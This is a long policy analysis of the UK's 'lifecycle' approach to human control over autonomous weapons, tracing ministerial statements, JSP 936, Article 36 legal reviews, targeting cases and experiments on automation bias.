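This arrangement was clearer than the 2018 diagram, and its middle group brought the account closer to actual attacks. But ministers did not adopt the committee's view that target selection and attack matter most, or say which of the controls "during use" a force could omit. That group includes both setting limits before launch and monitoring the weapon afterwards. Only monitoring gives a commander a chance to react when a civilian bus drives into the valley, and only if someone can still call off the munition.

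The committee had asked for a demonstration, but in their public answer ministers mostly described the layered approach, writing that it "will ensure" that commanders understand their systems and have effective controls. They gave no example of a weapon on which those controls had worked or failed. Committee members also had private briefings, so they may have learned more than the public did.

Ministers rejected the committee's proposal to define a system as fully autonomous if, once activated, it can identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further intervention. Their reason was more strategic than the one officials had given in 2018. They said campaigners and some states tended to treat any official definition as the starting point for a ban, and called this a "threat to UK Defence interests", particularly given Russia's war in Ukraine.

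Ministers also used the lifecycle account to object to the proposed definition. They argued that the definition is based on what a system could do in one part of its lifecycle and leaves out the controls that people apply in other parts. For instance, a munition might be able to choose its own targets, but its commander has locked it so that the crew must approve every strike. Ministers feared that a ban based on capability would still cover that munition.

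That objection is reasonable against a badly drafted ban but weaker against a definition, because a government can define a class of weapons and then regulate those weapons according to how armed forces use them. Ministers acknowledged that the committee did not intend its wording as the basis for a prohibition, but still refused to adopt any official definition "at this time".

### From involvement to control

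The UK's most complete recent statement is its 2024 *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*. The government wrote that context-appropriate human involvement "must result in meaningful human control", and that this control must satisfy British policies, ethical principles and obligations under international humanitarian law.

The sentence treats involvement as a means and requires control as the result. Suppose that engineers, testers, lawyers and instructors have all worked on the munition over the valley, but the crew has never learned that its sensor confuses tractors with tanks. Under the 2022 wording, an official could argue that involving people at every stage was enough. The 2024 wording would also require the official to show that this involvement gave people meaningful control, and it is hard to see how it could have if the crew didn't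 know the weapon's main defect.

Apart from its obligations under IHL, the government still decides how to apply the standard. The submission sets no threshold for how much control is sufficient. The UK also omits the end of the campaigners' phrase, "over individual attacks". A British official could therefore say that people have meaningful control over a weapon system as a whole without claiming that anyone has judged each attack.

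Some other changes in the submission are worth noting:

- Officials required suitable human involvement both in developing a weapon and in using it. This excludes the extreme position that good design alone is enough, although the decision to launch might satisfy the requirement about use.
- They extended the lifecycle to changes made after a weapon enters service, including changes to the place or manner of its use. A munition that the army bought for deserts and later wants to use near villages would need fresh attention.
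- They added "temporal factors" to the list of things that determine the right kind of involvement, but left out the comparison between the sea and the city that had made the list concrete.
- They denied that the lifecycle approach shifts command accountability on to developers.

The submission also changes the meaning of the UK's promise not to develop fully autonomous weapons. It describes them as weapons that lack "context appropriate human involvement" or for which no human is responsible and accountable. Such weapons could be built, so the promise now excludes something, whereas in 2018 it excluded no real weapon. But the government decides what involvement is appropriate. If it is satisfied with the involvement in a particular weapon, that weapon is not fully autonomous by the submission's description, and the promise does not cover it.

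### The account in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 delegates in Geneva were discussing a similar phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", in the rolling text. At an online consultation on 28 May, the GGE's chair asked whether IHL always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise control earlier. Varella (2025) summarised the replies in *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* for Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that monitors the talks.

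The UK supported the phrase and defined "judgement" and "control" separately. According to Varella's summary of the British remarks, judgement is the ability to decide or form an objective opinion about what to do, for example where, when and how to use a weapon. Control is the means of ensuring human intervention across the weapon's lifecycle and of controlling its effects when in use. This definition kept the lifecycle account in almost the same words but added a requirement about effects. Under this wording, a state would have to explain how someone limits what the weapon does during an operation, in addition to describing its testing and training.

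The British delegation also conceded to the United States, which opposed the phrase, that human control is not a separate requirement of IHL. But it called control "essential" to ensure compliance, while the American delegation described it as one measure among several. The difference could matter for a weapon that performs very well in tests. An American official might argue that its proven accuracy makes up for limited control, but a British official, to be consistent, would have to insist on control as well.

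The UK was more cautious about turning such language into law. Later that year, 42 states, including France and Germany, said that the draft elements were ready for negotiation, but the UK did not join them (Moyes, 2025, *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*). In November the UK government's *Working paper* (2025) backed the rolling text as the basis for further discussion. Its single paragraph on autonomous weapons mentions neither the lifecycle nor human control, though it is mainly about procedure. The December version of the rolling text, from the CCW GGE on LAWS, does include a provision that states should ensure context-appropriate human judgement and control "across the lifecycle of LAWS".

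There are fewer British documents from the 2026 talks. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists five working papers for the GGE's two sessions that year, from Egypt, Türkiye, the Red Cross, the chair and a private association, and none from the UK. Delegates also speak from the floor, so the lack of a UK paper is not evidence that the UK abandoned the account. The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript. The UK therefore did not block the report, but that does not amount to restating its national position.

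### Removing the human "when required"

Al Carns, then armed forces minister, told the Financial Times in May 2026 that "there must be a human in the loop", but that Britain must be able to remove the human "when required", because its adversaries would not care about having one. He said this was consistent with current policy, and that some British missiles could already fly forward, identify targets and strike them.

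The lifecycle account would allow such a strike. It has never required a person to approve each engagement, and the 2024 explanation lists the nature of the threat among the factors that determine how and when humans are involved. If people had reviewed and tested the missile, trained its crew and limited its targets, area and time, officials could say that a human had been involved throughout. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) described British officials as considering whether to lift a requirement that humans always choose targets, but the UK had no such requirement if choosing means picking out the particular vehicle.

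The Financial Times also reported that some officials wanted human involvement in selecting and engaging targets to become optional. This would fit the 2022 policy, as ministers have explained it, if the officials meant only that humans need not approve each strike. It would break the policy if they meant that a force could use the weapon without any human judgement about targets, place or time, because under the policy there "must" be human involvement, and the 2024 submission extends this to use. It is a weakness of the British wording that both proposals can be described in the same way, and that an outsider can't tell from the policy which one a minister has in mind.

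In *The Defence Investment Plan*, published in June 2026, the UK government promised to set out policy frameworks on "Dependable AI" and on the "Responsible Use of AI". The plan also allocates £1.8 billion over four years to a Digital Targeting Web, a network that will connect "sensors", "deciders" and "effectors" so that British forces can strike faster. The passage on the network does not specify that the deciders must be people.

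## What do people decide at each stage of a British weapon's life?

Suppose the British army buys the munition over the valley, and the supplier trains its matching software on thousands of labelled pictures of vehicles. The people who deal with the weapon before launch mostly work under written rules, and enough of those rules are public for us to follow it from one stage to the next.

Three documents describe most of the process. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) explains how military lawyers check new weapons. The ministry's rulebook for artificial intelligence is *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as Joint Service Publication 936 or JSP 936. The UK government's *Voluntary Report on the Implementation of International Humanitarian Law at Domestic Level* (2024) is the fullest public source on training, planning and use.

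| Stage | Who decides, and under what rule | What this settles for a later attack | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of need | Capability planners and senior officials; risk assessment under JSP 936 | The army wants a weapon against armour, and a named level of authority must approve it | Whether any particular vehicle is worth attacking |
| Design and human factors | Project engineers and the supplier; JSP 936 and JSP 912 | Sensor, target profile, available limits on area and time, any means of calling the weapon off | Which limits a crew will set |
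| Testing | Testers and a separate verification team; JSP 936 | Error rates in known conditions | Whether the next match is an error |
| Legal weapon review | Military lawyers; Article 36 of Additional Protocol I | Whether the expected use is lawful, and with what restrictions | Whether a given attack is lawful |
| Acceptance | Investment committees and the command that receives the weapon; JSP 936 | The force may use the weapon and has accepted its known risks | How well crews understand those risks |
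| Training | The three services; JSP 936 and the duty to teach IHL | What crews know about the weapon and the law | What they notice under pressure |
| Rules of engagement and mission planning | Commanders, with legal advisers under Article 82 | Place, period, type of target, number of munitions | What enters the area after launch |
| Use | Commander and crew; IHL and the British military manual | The decision to launch | Later events, if nobody can recall the weapon |
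| Assessment afterwards | The force that used the weapon | Corrections for later attacks | The harm already done |
| Modification | Project team, testers and lawyers; JSP 936 and Article 36 | The weapon's new behaviour and limits | Whether crews who trained on the old version understand the new one |

### The ministry's rules for AI

JSP 936 applies from the moment someone identifies a possible use for AI until the equipment leaves service. Staff must follow instructions that use the word "must", while "should" marks recommended practice. The rulebook covers machines that do tasks normally requiring human intelligence, including software trained to recognise vehicles. It might not cover a cruder munition that dives on any strong heat source, even though the ICRC would call it an autonomous weapon. Lawyers would still have to review the munition.

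A team may depart from a requirement in the instructions that it cannot meet, provided that it assesses and manages the extra risk. In a cover note, officials at the UK Ministry of Defence call the document "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still unfinished.

At the start of a project, the team must assess its ethical risks and rate them on a scale from minor to critical. The rating determines who approves the project. A command can approve minor and moderate risks itself. Major risks go to a committee that oversees the whole of defence. Severe and critical risks go to the second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers.

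Teams rate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. Suppose the munition's main danger is that it might attack tractors, and the safeguard is an order to keep it away from farmland. The team might rate the risk as moderate because it assumes crews will receive and obey the order, in which case no minister would see the project. The ministry singles out AI in "kinetic effects", which includes weapons, for special attention, but a team has to refer such a project to the central AI policy unit only if its risk rating is high enough.

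None of this is likely to rule out a whole type of weapon. Officials decline to list acceptable and unacceptable systems because they think compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. They accept that a concept might be impossible to deliver responsibly, but think it "much more likely" that teams can deliver it if they follow the process. So at this first stage officials decide how carefully to build the munition and who has to sign for it, more than whether the army should have it.

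### Designing for control

Under JSP 936, designers must divide the work between people and the machine in every mode of operation, and show that people remain in control of the system's effects and accountable for them. They must also define the conditions in which the AI has to work, which engineers call its operational design domain. For the munition, these might be daylight, dry ground and a list of vehicle types. Designers also need a way to limit what the system does, for example by place, time or function.

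For each agreed context of use, the team must set out where humans are involved and who is accountable for the weapon. If the context changes, the team must review both. This comes close to a written lifecycle account of one weapon and would be very useful to outsiders, but the ministry appears not to have published a completed one. Teams must also apply JSP 912, the ministry's general human factors rules, although officials note that these do not specifically address AI.

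Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, offer a way to write human control into a specification. Both work at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the ministry's research laboratory, and they draw on four years of work by a NATO research group. They state that the paper is not ministry policy. Their method goes roughly like this:

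1. Start from a working description of control. People have it if they can make informed choices in time to influence the system, either to bring about an effect they want or to prevent one they don't.
2. Break control into six dimensions: freedom to choose between courses of action, ability to change the system's behaviour, time to decide, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and ability to predict what it will do. Each is a matter of degree. A user may change the system's behaviour in real time or by setting limits beforehand.
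3. Write requirements for each dimension in the form that engineers use, where a system "SHALL" provide something. One example is that it shall give a trained person the information to understand the likely future situation in which it will act without supervision.
4. Fill in the blanks. The sample requirements contain bracketed words such as "[sufficient time]", and each project has to analyse its own system and replace them with measurable values.
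5. Attach an acceptance test to each requirement, often with real users in a live or simulated setting, and measure how both the users and the system perform.
6. Treat the loss of human involvement as a project risk, and assess control again when engineers retrain the system or a force takes it somewhere new.

The sample requirement about the future situation fits the munition over the valley almost exactly, because nobody supervises it after launch. In an invented example, a project team might show trained crews the intelligence for fifty simulated launches and ask them to predict what traffic will cross the valley in the next hour. The army would accept the munition only if the crews were right at least 45 times. If the crews fell short, the team could shorten the flight, shrink the search area or give crews better information.

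These requirements improve on a list of stages because a weapon can fail to meet them. But Boardman and McNeish give no numbers, so a rushed project team could settle on 30 where a cautious one would require 45. The requirements also cover only what the technology makes possible. A crew may have an excellent control for limiting the search area and still set the area too wide.

Boardman and McNeish leave two hard problems for later work: how people keep control when many AI systems interact, and how a force can reassess control quickly during an operation. According to the trade publication Nordic Defence Sector, a NATO research group on human control has identified 17 possible methods for human control, starting with design guidelines.

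### What a test result tells a commander

JSP 936 requires teams to keep three sets of data apart. Engineers train the software on one set and use another to judge when it is ready, while a separate team uses the third for an independent check. Testers must cover the whole range of intended conditions, including the edges, and show that the system behaves safely outside that range.

They mostly produce rates. Officials at the UK Ministry of Defence concede that it can be impossible to explain how a trained system reached an individual decision, but argue that people can still understand its overall level of risk. That is a fair basis for deciding whether to buy a weapon, but a commander needs to know the risk in the particular place where it will be used.

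Suppose tests show that the munition mistakes one tractor in a hundred for a tank. If one tractor crosses the valley and no tank appears, the chance of a wrongful strike is 1%. If fifty tractors cross and the errors are independent, the chance rises to about 40% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), even though the munition is just as accurate. The errors may not be independent, because all fifty farmers might drive the one model that the software always gets wrong. Testers can measure the error rate, but estimating how many tractors will cross takes someone who knows the valley at harvest time.

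### The legal weapon review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". The duty also covers new means and methods of warfare, and British lawyers interpret it widely. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, they review sights, laser designators, data links and software that processes target data, as well as new uses of existing equipment. The munition's matching software would therefore need a review even if the army fitted it to a missile it already owned. If the lawyers conclude that an item needs no review, as they might for a new radio, they record that decision in a "non-review".

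A small team does this work at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, a ministry think tank in Shrivenham. In 2016 its legal branch had one lawyer each from the navy, army and air force, all qualified barristers or solicitors serving tours of about three years. The centre is independent of the three services' chains of command, but it is part of the ministry seeking to acquire the weapon.

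One lawyer follows the weapon through its development and asks for all the relevant documents, including results of live firing and computer modelling. That lawyer sends a draft review to the procurement team, which confirms that the technical description is right. A second lawyer then checks and signs the final advice. Reviews take place at three points: when the ministry commits money to developing a capability, when it commits to buying a particular weapon, and when the finished weapon enters service. For an urgent purchase, the lawyers may give their advice orally and write it up later, but the weapon cannot enter service without their advice.

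No lawyer can examine every conceivable use of a weapon. The ICRC explains that a state need only determine whether the law would prohibit the weapon's "normal or expected use". Reviewers still can't look at the hardware alone, because the same weapon may pass the review for one use and fail it for another.

The lawyers might expect the munition to be used against armoured columns in open country with little civilian traffic. They would ask whether its sensor can distinguish armour from other vehicles there, and whether a commander could foresee the effects of letting it search for an hour. They might approve the munition on condition that nobody launches it within five kilometres of a town. The ICRC says the purpose of Article 36 includes imposing such restrictions, as well as keeping out weapons that would break the law in all circumstances.

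The lawyers do not judge individual attacks. They may finish their work years before the launch, without knowing which valley the crew will choose, who will be driving through it, or what military advantage the commander will expect from destroying a tank that day. Even if they restrict the weapon's use in towns, the commander must still judge whether to use it on a busy farm road in open country.

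However, more depends on the review of an autonomous weapon than on the review of a rifle. Lawyers who approve a rifle can leave the choice of whom to shoot to the soldier. With the munition, the choice of vehicle depends on a profile the lawyers examined, so any mistake they made about the profile will recur in launch after launch.

The defence minister Baroness Goldie explained in 2022 how the lawyers' restrictions reach the crew, saying that the assessment is "fed into usage instructions and authorities on particular systems", according to Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022). That partly answers one of the questions the UK put to the GGE the same year. Russell Buchan, a professor of international law at Reading, argues that states should in any case understand the duty this way, as a process that helps to inform commanders how they can use AI lawfully.

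### Putting the weapon into service

When developers hand the munition to an operational command, a Responsible AI Senior Officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk of using it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 commands and agencies that each have such an officer, and describes the role as "strategic and facilitative". The officers set up procedures and submit a yearly statement, but they don't test or certify systems, so whoever accepts the munition's risks will depend on other people's measurements of them.

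There may also be less time for this than before. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) reports that since April 2026 the ministry has sent software, AI and off-the-shelf equipment through a three-month fast lane. Contracts worth more than £20 million had previously taken an average of 6.5 years to award. The 2016 guidance on weapon reviews describes lawyers who find legal problems early because they stay in constant contact with procurement teams during a slow process. If the army bought the munition off the shelf, the lawyers might have a few weeks to understand software that someone else had trained. A supplier with years of test data ready could make up for some of this. The minister Luke Pollard told Parliament in October 2025 that AI from outside the ministry must meet the same standards as the ministry's own (Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025)).

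Instructors have to pass on what the testers learned. According to JSP 936, training should help users judge how far they can trust a system in different conditions, and covering the awkward cases is essential. All army personnel must also take a course on operational law every year, and those who deploy receive further training for the mission. If this goes well, the crew considers the tractor problem before a launch.

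### Planning and launching an attack

The commander who plans an operation is the first person who has to consider a real place with people in it, since everyone at the earlier stages has dealt with a type of weapon.

The British manual on the law of armed conflict, as quoted by the UK government, lists what a commander should take into account when choosing how to attack:

- the importance of the target and the urgency of the situation
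- intelligence about what the target is for, and when
- the characteristics of the target itself
- the available weapons, with their range, accuracy and radius of effect
- terrain, weather and time of day
- the proximity of civilians and protected objects
- the risks to the commander's own troops

NATO's doctrine on joint targeting also requires a legal assessment before "any engagement". The passage the UK government quotes does not specify how many engagements one assessment may cover, so it would not resolve the dispute about the size of an "attack" for a British commander with two hundred munitions.

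Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to have legal advisers available, "when necessary", to advise commanders at the appropriate level. All three British services employ uniformed lawyers who give this advice at the operational and tactical levels, and British guidance counts the legal adviser among a commander's principal staff officers. Unlike the reviewers in Shrivenham, these lawyers can look at a map of the valley and ask who farms there.

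Legal advisers advise the commander, who makes the decision. The requirement to make them available "when necessary" does not mean that every crew has one. Advisers also need to know what restrictions the weapon review imposed and what the tests found, because otherwise they may misjudge the munition even if they understand the law.

Rules of engagement, the orders on when a force may use its weapons, can then pass the limits on to the crew. JSP 936 says only that teams may need to assess how an AI system affects those rules.

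During operations, staff must monitor the system's performance and check that its surroundings still match the conditions its designers approved it for. If it behaves outside acceptable limits, they must take it out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it. With a munition that has no radio link, a crew can only do this between launches. If the crew learns that one munition has hit a farmer's tractor, it must stop launching the others, which may protect other farmers.

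### When a change calls for a new review

Boardman and McNeish want forces to examine, after a mission, how people used a system as well as how the technology performed. They also want forces to give staff a way to report losing control of the system. If such a debrief uncovered the tractor problem, the supplier would gather more pictures of tractors, retrain the software and send the army an update.

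JSP 936 requires testers to check the old behaviour as well as the new, because a retrained system can lose abilities it had. The updated munition might ignore tractors but start to miss some tanks or confuse them with combine harvesters. The team also has to show that any substantial change of computer hardware or operating system has not harmed performance.

The UK Ministry of Defence promises a further legal review after "any change" in a system's use or capability. Read literally, this covers both the update, which alters what the munition will attack, and a decision to move the munition from desert to farmland without changing its software. It presumably would not cover a correction to the battery display. Many cases in between are doubtful, such as a small adjustment to how close a match must be, and the ministry's published guidance sets no threshold for them.

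A weapon that continues to learn in service is harder to review. If each flight alters the profile slightly, the army never uses quite the same weapon that the lawyers reviewed. The lawyers can't review it again after every flight, but if they wait until the changes are obvious, crews will have been using a weapon whose lawfulness nobody has determined.

It might work for lawyers to review in advance the whole range of behaviour the software is allowed to learn, and to review the weapon again when measurements show it nearing the limit of that range. JSP 936 partly supports this approach, since it calls for teams to plan how they will control learning in service, but that passage does not mention legal reviews. If nobody can predict what a weapon might learn to attack, the army would do better to switch off the learning during operations. In its 2022 outline for a manual, the UK asked other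 states whether a system that learns needs a new review. The UK's 2016 guidance already implies that it does whenever the learning changes what the system can do.

### What outsiders can check

The rules are fairly open, but most of the results are not. Anyone can read Part 1 of JSP 936, although the public version replaces references to some internal policies with a placeholder. Part 2, with the toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not public, according to Military Ethics, a website whose training materials Dstl helped to create. The ministry undertook to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026, but the ministry appears not to have published a later version of Part 1. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the ministry's Defence AI Centre did publish practical guidance in 2026, an *AI Practitioner's Handbook* organised broadly by lifecycle stage.

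There is some public evidence about how staff apply the rules. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record that the army and the Submarine Delivery Agency were to brief outside experts on their efforts. In its 2025 report on the senior officers' statements, the ministry says that responsible use of AI is at "a formative stage" and names a shortage of qualified staff as the most significant challenge in all of the statements. But the report summarises the statements without printing them and discusses no particular weapon. The ministry also promises to act on "the report's recommendations", but the report doesn't list any.

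Working from the published directive, independent analysts Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow found eight areas of difficulty in applying JSP 936 in June 2026, including the management of evidence and the interaction between people and AI, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. A study of this kind can show that a rule is hard to follow, but not whether the people working on a given weapon followed it.

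Outsiders know least about the weapon reviews. The ministry points out that reviews contain classified material about how weapons perform, which is a good reason to withhold much of their content, but a weaker reason to withhold a list of the systems that lawyers have reviewed or the number they restricted or rejected. The organisation Article 36 (2016) notes that international law does not require states to share their reviews, that no international body oversees them, and that there are no established international standards for carrying them out.

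An older case suggests why some outside checking would be worthwhile. The armed forces minister Nick Harvey told MPs that a ministry review had found depleted uranium munitions permissible under the Geneva Conventions. The review had never happened, according to the organisation Article 36, citing a report in the Guardian. Harvey apologised, said he had made the mistake in good faith, and ordered a review. Even the minister responsible for the armed forces had therefore not known whether a particular review existed. He also told Parliament that more than 1,800 weapons and systems in the inventory at the time had entered service before the duty to review weapons began to bind the UK in 1999, and that everything since had been formally reviewed. Article 36 had to file a freedom of information request to try to find out which systems those were.

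## Why might control at the moment of engagement not be enough?

Suppose the army changes the munition over the valley so that it cannot strike without permission. When it finds a match, it sends a picture to a soldier's tablet, with the vehicle boxed and labelled "tank", and the soldier has fifteen seconds to approve or refuse the strike. A person now judges every engagement, but engineers decided how much of the road the picture shows, and planners decided how many munitions one soldier must watch. Supporters of the lifecycle account can argue that choices like these largely determine how good the soldier's decision can be.

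### What the person at the screen can know

A distant operator knows the target only through an interface, the screens and controls that connect a person to a machine. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, treats the interface as a window. A soldier using a tablet cannot see a farmyard beside the road if it lies outside the area shown on the screen.

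If designers show only the box and the label, the soldier has nothing to check the label against, but if they add sensor readings and an explanation of how the software reached its answer, the soldier may not be able to take it all in. Puscas warns that displays meant to explain AI can compromise control. She still wants operators to be able to step in when other controls falter or the plan no longer fits events. But they can do so only if engineers have made the interface usable and instructors have trained them to use it.

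Air defence crews have had this problem for decades. The Phalanx guns on British naval ships can reportedly track six targets at once and, in automatic mode, engage missiles without immediate human supervision, according to Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, describes how automation turned the operators of air defence systems into supervisors who have little useful to do until something happens, and then often have only a couple of seconds to decide. Bode concludes that by building weapons this way, armed forces have come to accept a smaller human role in particular uses of force. This supports the UK's account, since control may have to begin with design, but it is also uncomfortable for the UK because designers can remove that control.

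Psychology also gives reason to doubt that control at the moment of engagement is enough. The robotics professor Noel Sharkey told a meeting in Geneva that careful reasoning takes time and attention, according to Digital Watch's *Meaningful human control of weapons systems* (2018). If a program picks a target and asks for approval, people tend not to look for evidence against it. If they have only a short time to veto the strike, they are likely to accept whatever evidence is in front of them. Sharkey preferred that people take part in selecting targets from the start. That remedy concerns the last step, but designers decide whether the soldier selects, approves or vetoes.

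The number of decisions matters too. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) illustrates this with human analysts who identify a hundred lawful targets in a year and an AI system that produces fifty in a day. Unless the force hires many more people to check them, each target gets less attention. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes a commander who has ninety seconds to act on recommendations from a system that the commander neither built nor reviewed.

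Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) repeats reports that some Israeli soldiers had 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the early reporting was probably wrong, and that the force used the system in line with the confidence levels its commanders had accepted. If so, the important choice came when commanders set those levels, before any soldier reviewed a target.

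### What only designers can limit

A crew can choose where and when to launch a munition, but it cannot improve the sensor's ability to distinguish a tractor from a tank at that point. If the sensor cannot tell them apart, an order not to attack tractors only helps if the crew keeps the weapon away from farms. If designers give the munition a target profile that no tractor can match, that limit applies at every launch, even when the crew is tired or frightened.

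Speed can also force people to make targeting decisions when they design a weapon. Larry Lewis points out in a paper for CNA (2018), an American research organisation, that defenders have very little time to react to a supersonic missile skimming the sea. If nobody can examine each object as it arrives, someone has to decide beforehand what the defenders' gun may treat as a missile. An engineer might restrict it to objects that approach faster than any airliner flies.

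The article *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* contrasts "meaningful human certification" with meaningful human control and argues for settling such matters before use. But it also holds that autonomous weapons should not, for now, handle highly uncertain engagements, such as those with a suspected target that suddenly appears. That seems sensible, because designers can build in only the distinctions they thought of. Excluding tractors as targets, for example, would not protect a family that shelters beside a real tank on a particular afternoon, which designers cannot foresee.

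### How people already share control

The most practical argument for the lifecycle account is that armed forces don't currently concentrate control at the moment of engagement, even with ordinary weapons. Merel Ekelhof's *Operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018) draws on interviews and conversations with more than 50 people who have first-hand knowledge of targeting. It describes an F-16 pilot ordered to bomb a military compound on a night of thick cloud and heavy rain.

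Before take-off, the pilot receives a package with a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of the likely civilian harm and a recommended weapon. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot loads the coordinates and flies to within the bomb's range of the compound. A computer suggests when to release, the pilot presses a switch, and the bomb steers itself by satellite. The pilot does not gather intelligence about the compound or do any legal analysis, and probably never sees the compound.

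The pilot's role looks uncomfortably like the button-pressing that the organisation Article 36 rejected. Ekelhof thinks one could argue either way about whether this pilot exercises meaningful control, but she considers that the wrong question. She would ask how the military organisation as a whole ensures control over its critical targeting decisions. She answers that control is distributed among many people at different points in the targeting cycle, some of whom approve a target before anyone has chosen a weapon.

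Lewis starts with misidentification, in which soldiers deliberately fire at people they wrongly take for a threat. It accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan. In Kunar province in 2011, soldiers at an observation post saw people cutting grass with sickles on a ridge, close to a position from which the enemy had attacked before. To the soldiers, the people seemed to be digging, and one appeared to have a weapon slung over the back. The commander approved an attack, which killed a girl and wounded four others.

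From 2009 the international force in Afghanistan tried to reduce the number of judgements that soldiers had to make during combat. Planners placed snipers in advance so that units would have less need of artillery or air strikes. They also used surveillance to learn what ordinary life in an area looked like, so that soldiers were less likely to mistake farming for digging in. The force caused fewer civilian casualties over time, with no apparent loss of military effectiveness. This is what we would expect from Lewis's argument, but training and the commander's priorities also changed in the same period, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to earlier planning.

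Lewis also found that in Afghanistan, over the period he studied, drones had civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft, despite their good cameras and precise weapons. He blames the process around the drones. In Uruzgan in 2010, imagery analysts noticed children near a convoy and told a drone crew, but the troops who had to decide on the strike never learned of the report. Helicopters fired on the vehicles, and there were 23 civilian casualties. The same incident also supports control at the last moment, because the helicopter pilots stopped firing when they saw people in brightly coloured clothes running from the vehicles and realised that they might be women.

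Lewis wanted the CCW to focus on preventing mistaken attacks and treat human control as one way to do so, alongside testing and policy. He even suggested that using autonomous weapons might count as a feasible precaution under Additional Protocol I if they made fewer mistakes than the alternatives. British officials have generally not made that suggestion.

Ekelhof and Lewis give the UK good evidence for spreading control across the targeting cycle, but less for extending it to the years before that cycle begins. The staff in the F-16 example chose a particular compound, and the Afghan planners studied real villages. Their work came before the strike, but it concerned the actual place and sometimes the actual target. In the example of the munition over the valley, nobody chooses which vehicle to attack. The F-16 case shows that the person who presses the switch need not be the one who judges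 the attack, but it does not show that an engineer or tester can make that judgement.

### Experiments on people who check machines

The reliability of a final human approval depends partly on how well people catch a machine's mistakes. People may accept a machine's output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. They may also do the opposite and reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

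Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the UK. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their features and practised on five examples. They then had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten more aircraft, with parts hidden. After most answers, they received advice that the experimenters attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters also described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

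Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI seems to have made people more willing to defer to it. Skill at the task also mattered. People who had failed every practice round switched more than a quarter of the time on AI advice, compared with 18% of the time for people with perfect scores. These figures need careful interpretation because they include switches to the right answer as well as to the wrong one.

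Kahn and colleagues repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and looked separately at right and wrong advice. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had been to university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These are percentages of all such trials, including those in which the advice was right. In a statistical model restricted to wrong advice, the predicted rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

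Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion is the more common problem. I doubt the figure supports this conclusion.

The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in 44% of them, which should have produced about 519 trials with advice. The 516 cadet trials nearly match that total, so the count of "rejected" advice probably includes rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and had nothing to change.

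Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-placed trust, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. This result bears more directly on the lifecycle account, because a crew told that its munition has been through "extensive testing" may likewise trust it more, whether or not the tests included a tractor.

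The task was also easier than many real ones. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, whereas the soldier with the tablet sees the label "tank" first. The experiment could not measure failures to act when the machine gives no warning, and these failures matter a good deal to someone supervising a weapon.

Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross came closer to real targeting by building a replica of a military AI targeting aid. They used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve strikes based on intelligence from human officers than from the system, especially if the strike would cause heavy civilian harm. The difference disappeared when participants were given more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports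 no evidence of automation bias but stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations. An experiment can hardly reproduce conditions at the end of a long shift in which recommendations have arrived every few minutes.

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues in Australia showed people simulated battlefield scenes and asked them whether to shoot. Some participants used software that labels objects on a screen. In simple scenes, where participants trusted their own eyes, the labels made no significant difference.

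Research outside the armed forces is similarly mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it used experts on tasks that suited their expertise, while several of the nine that did used online workers with no stake in the answer.

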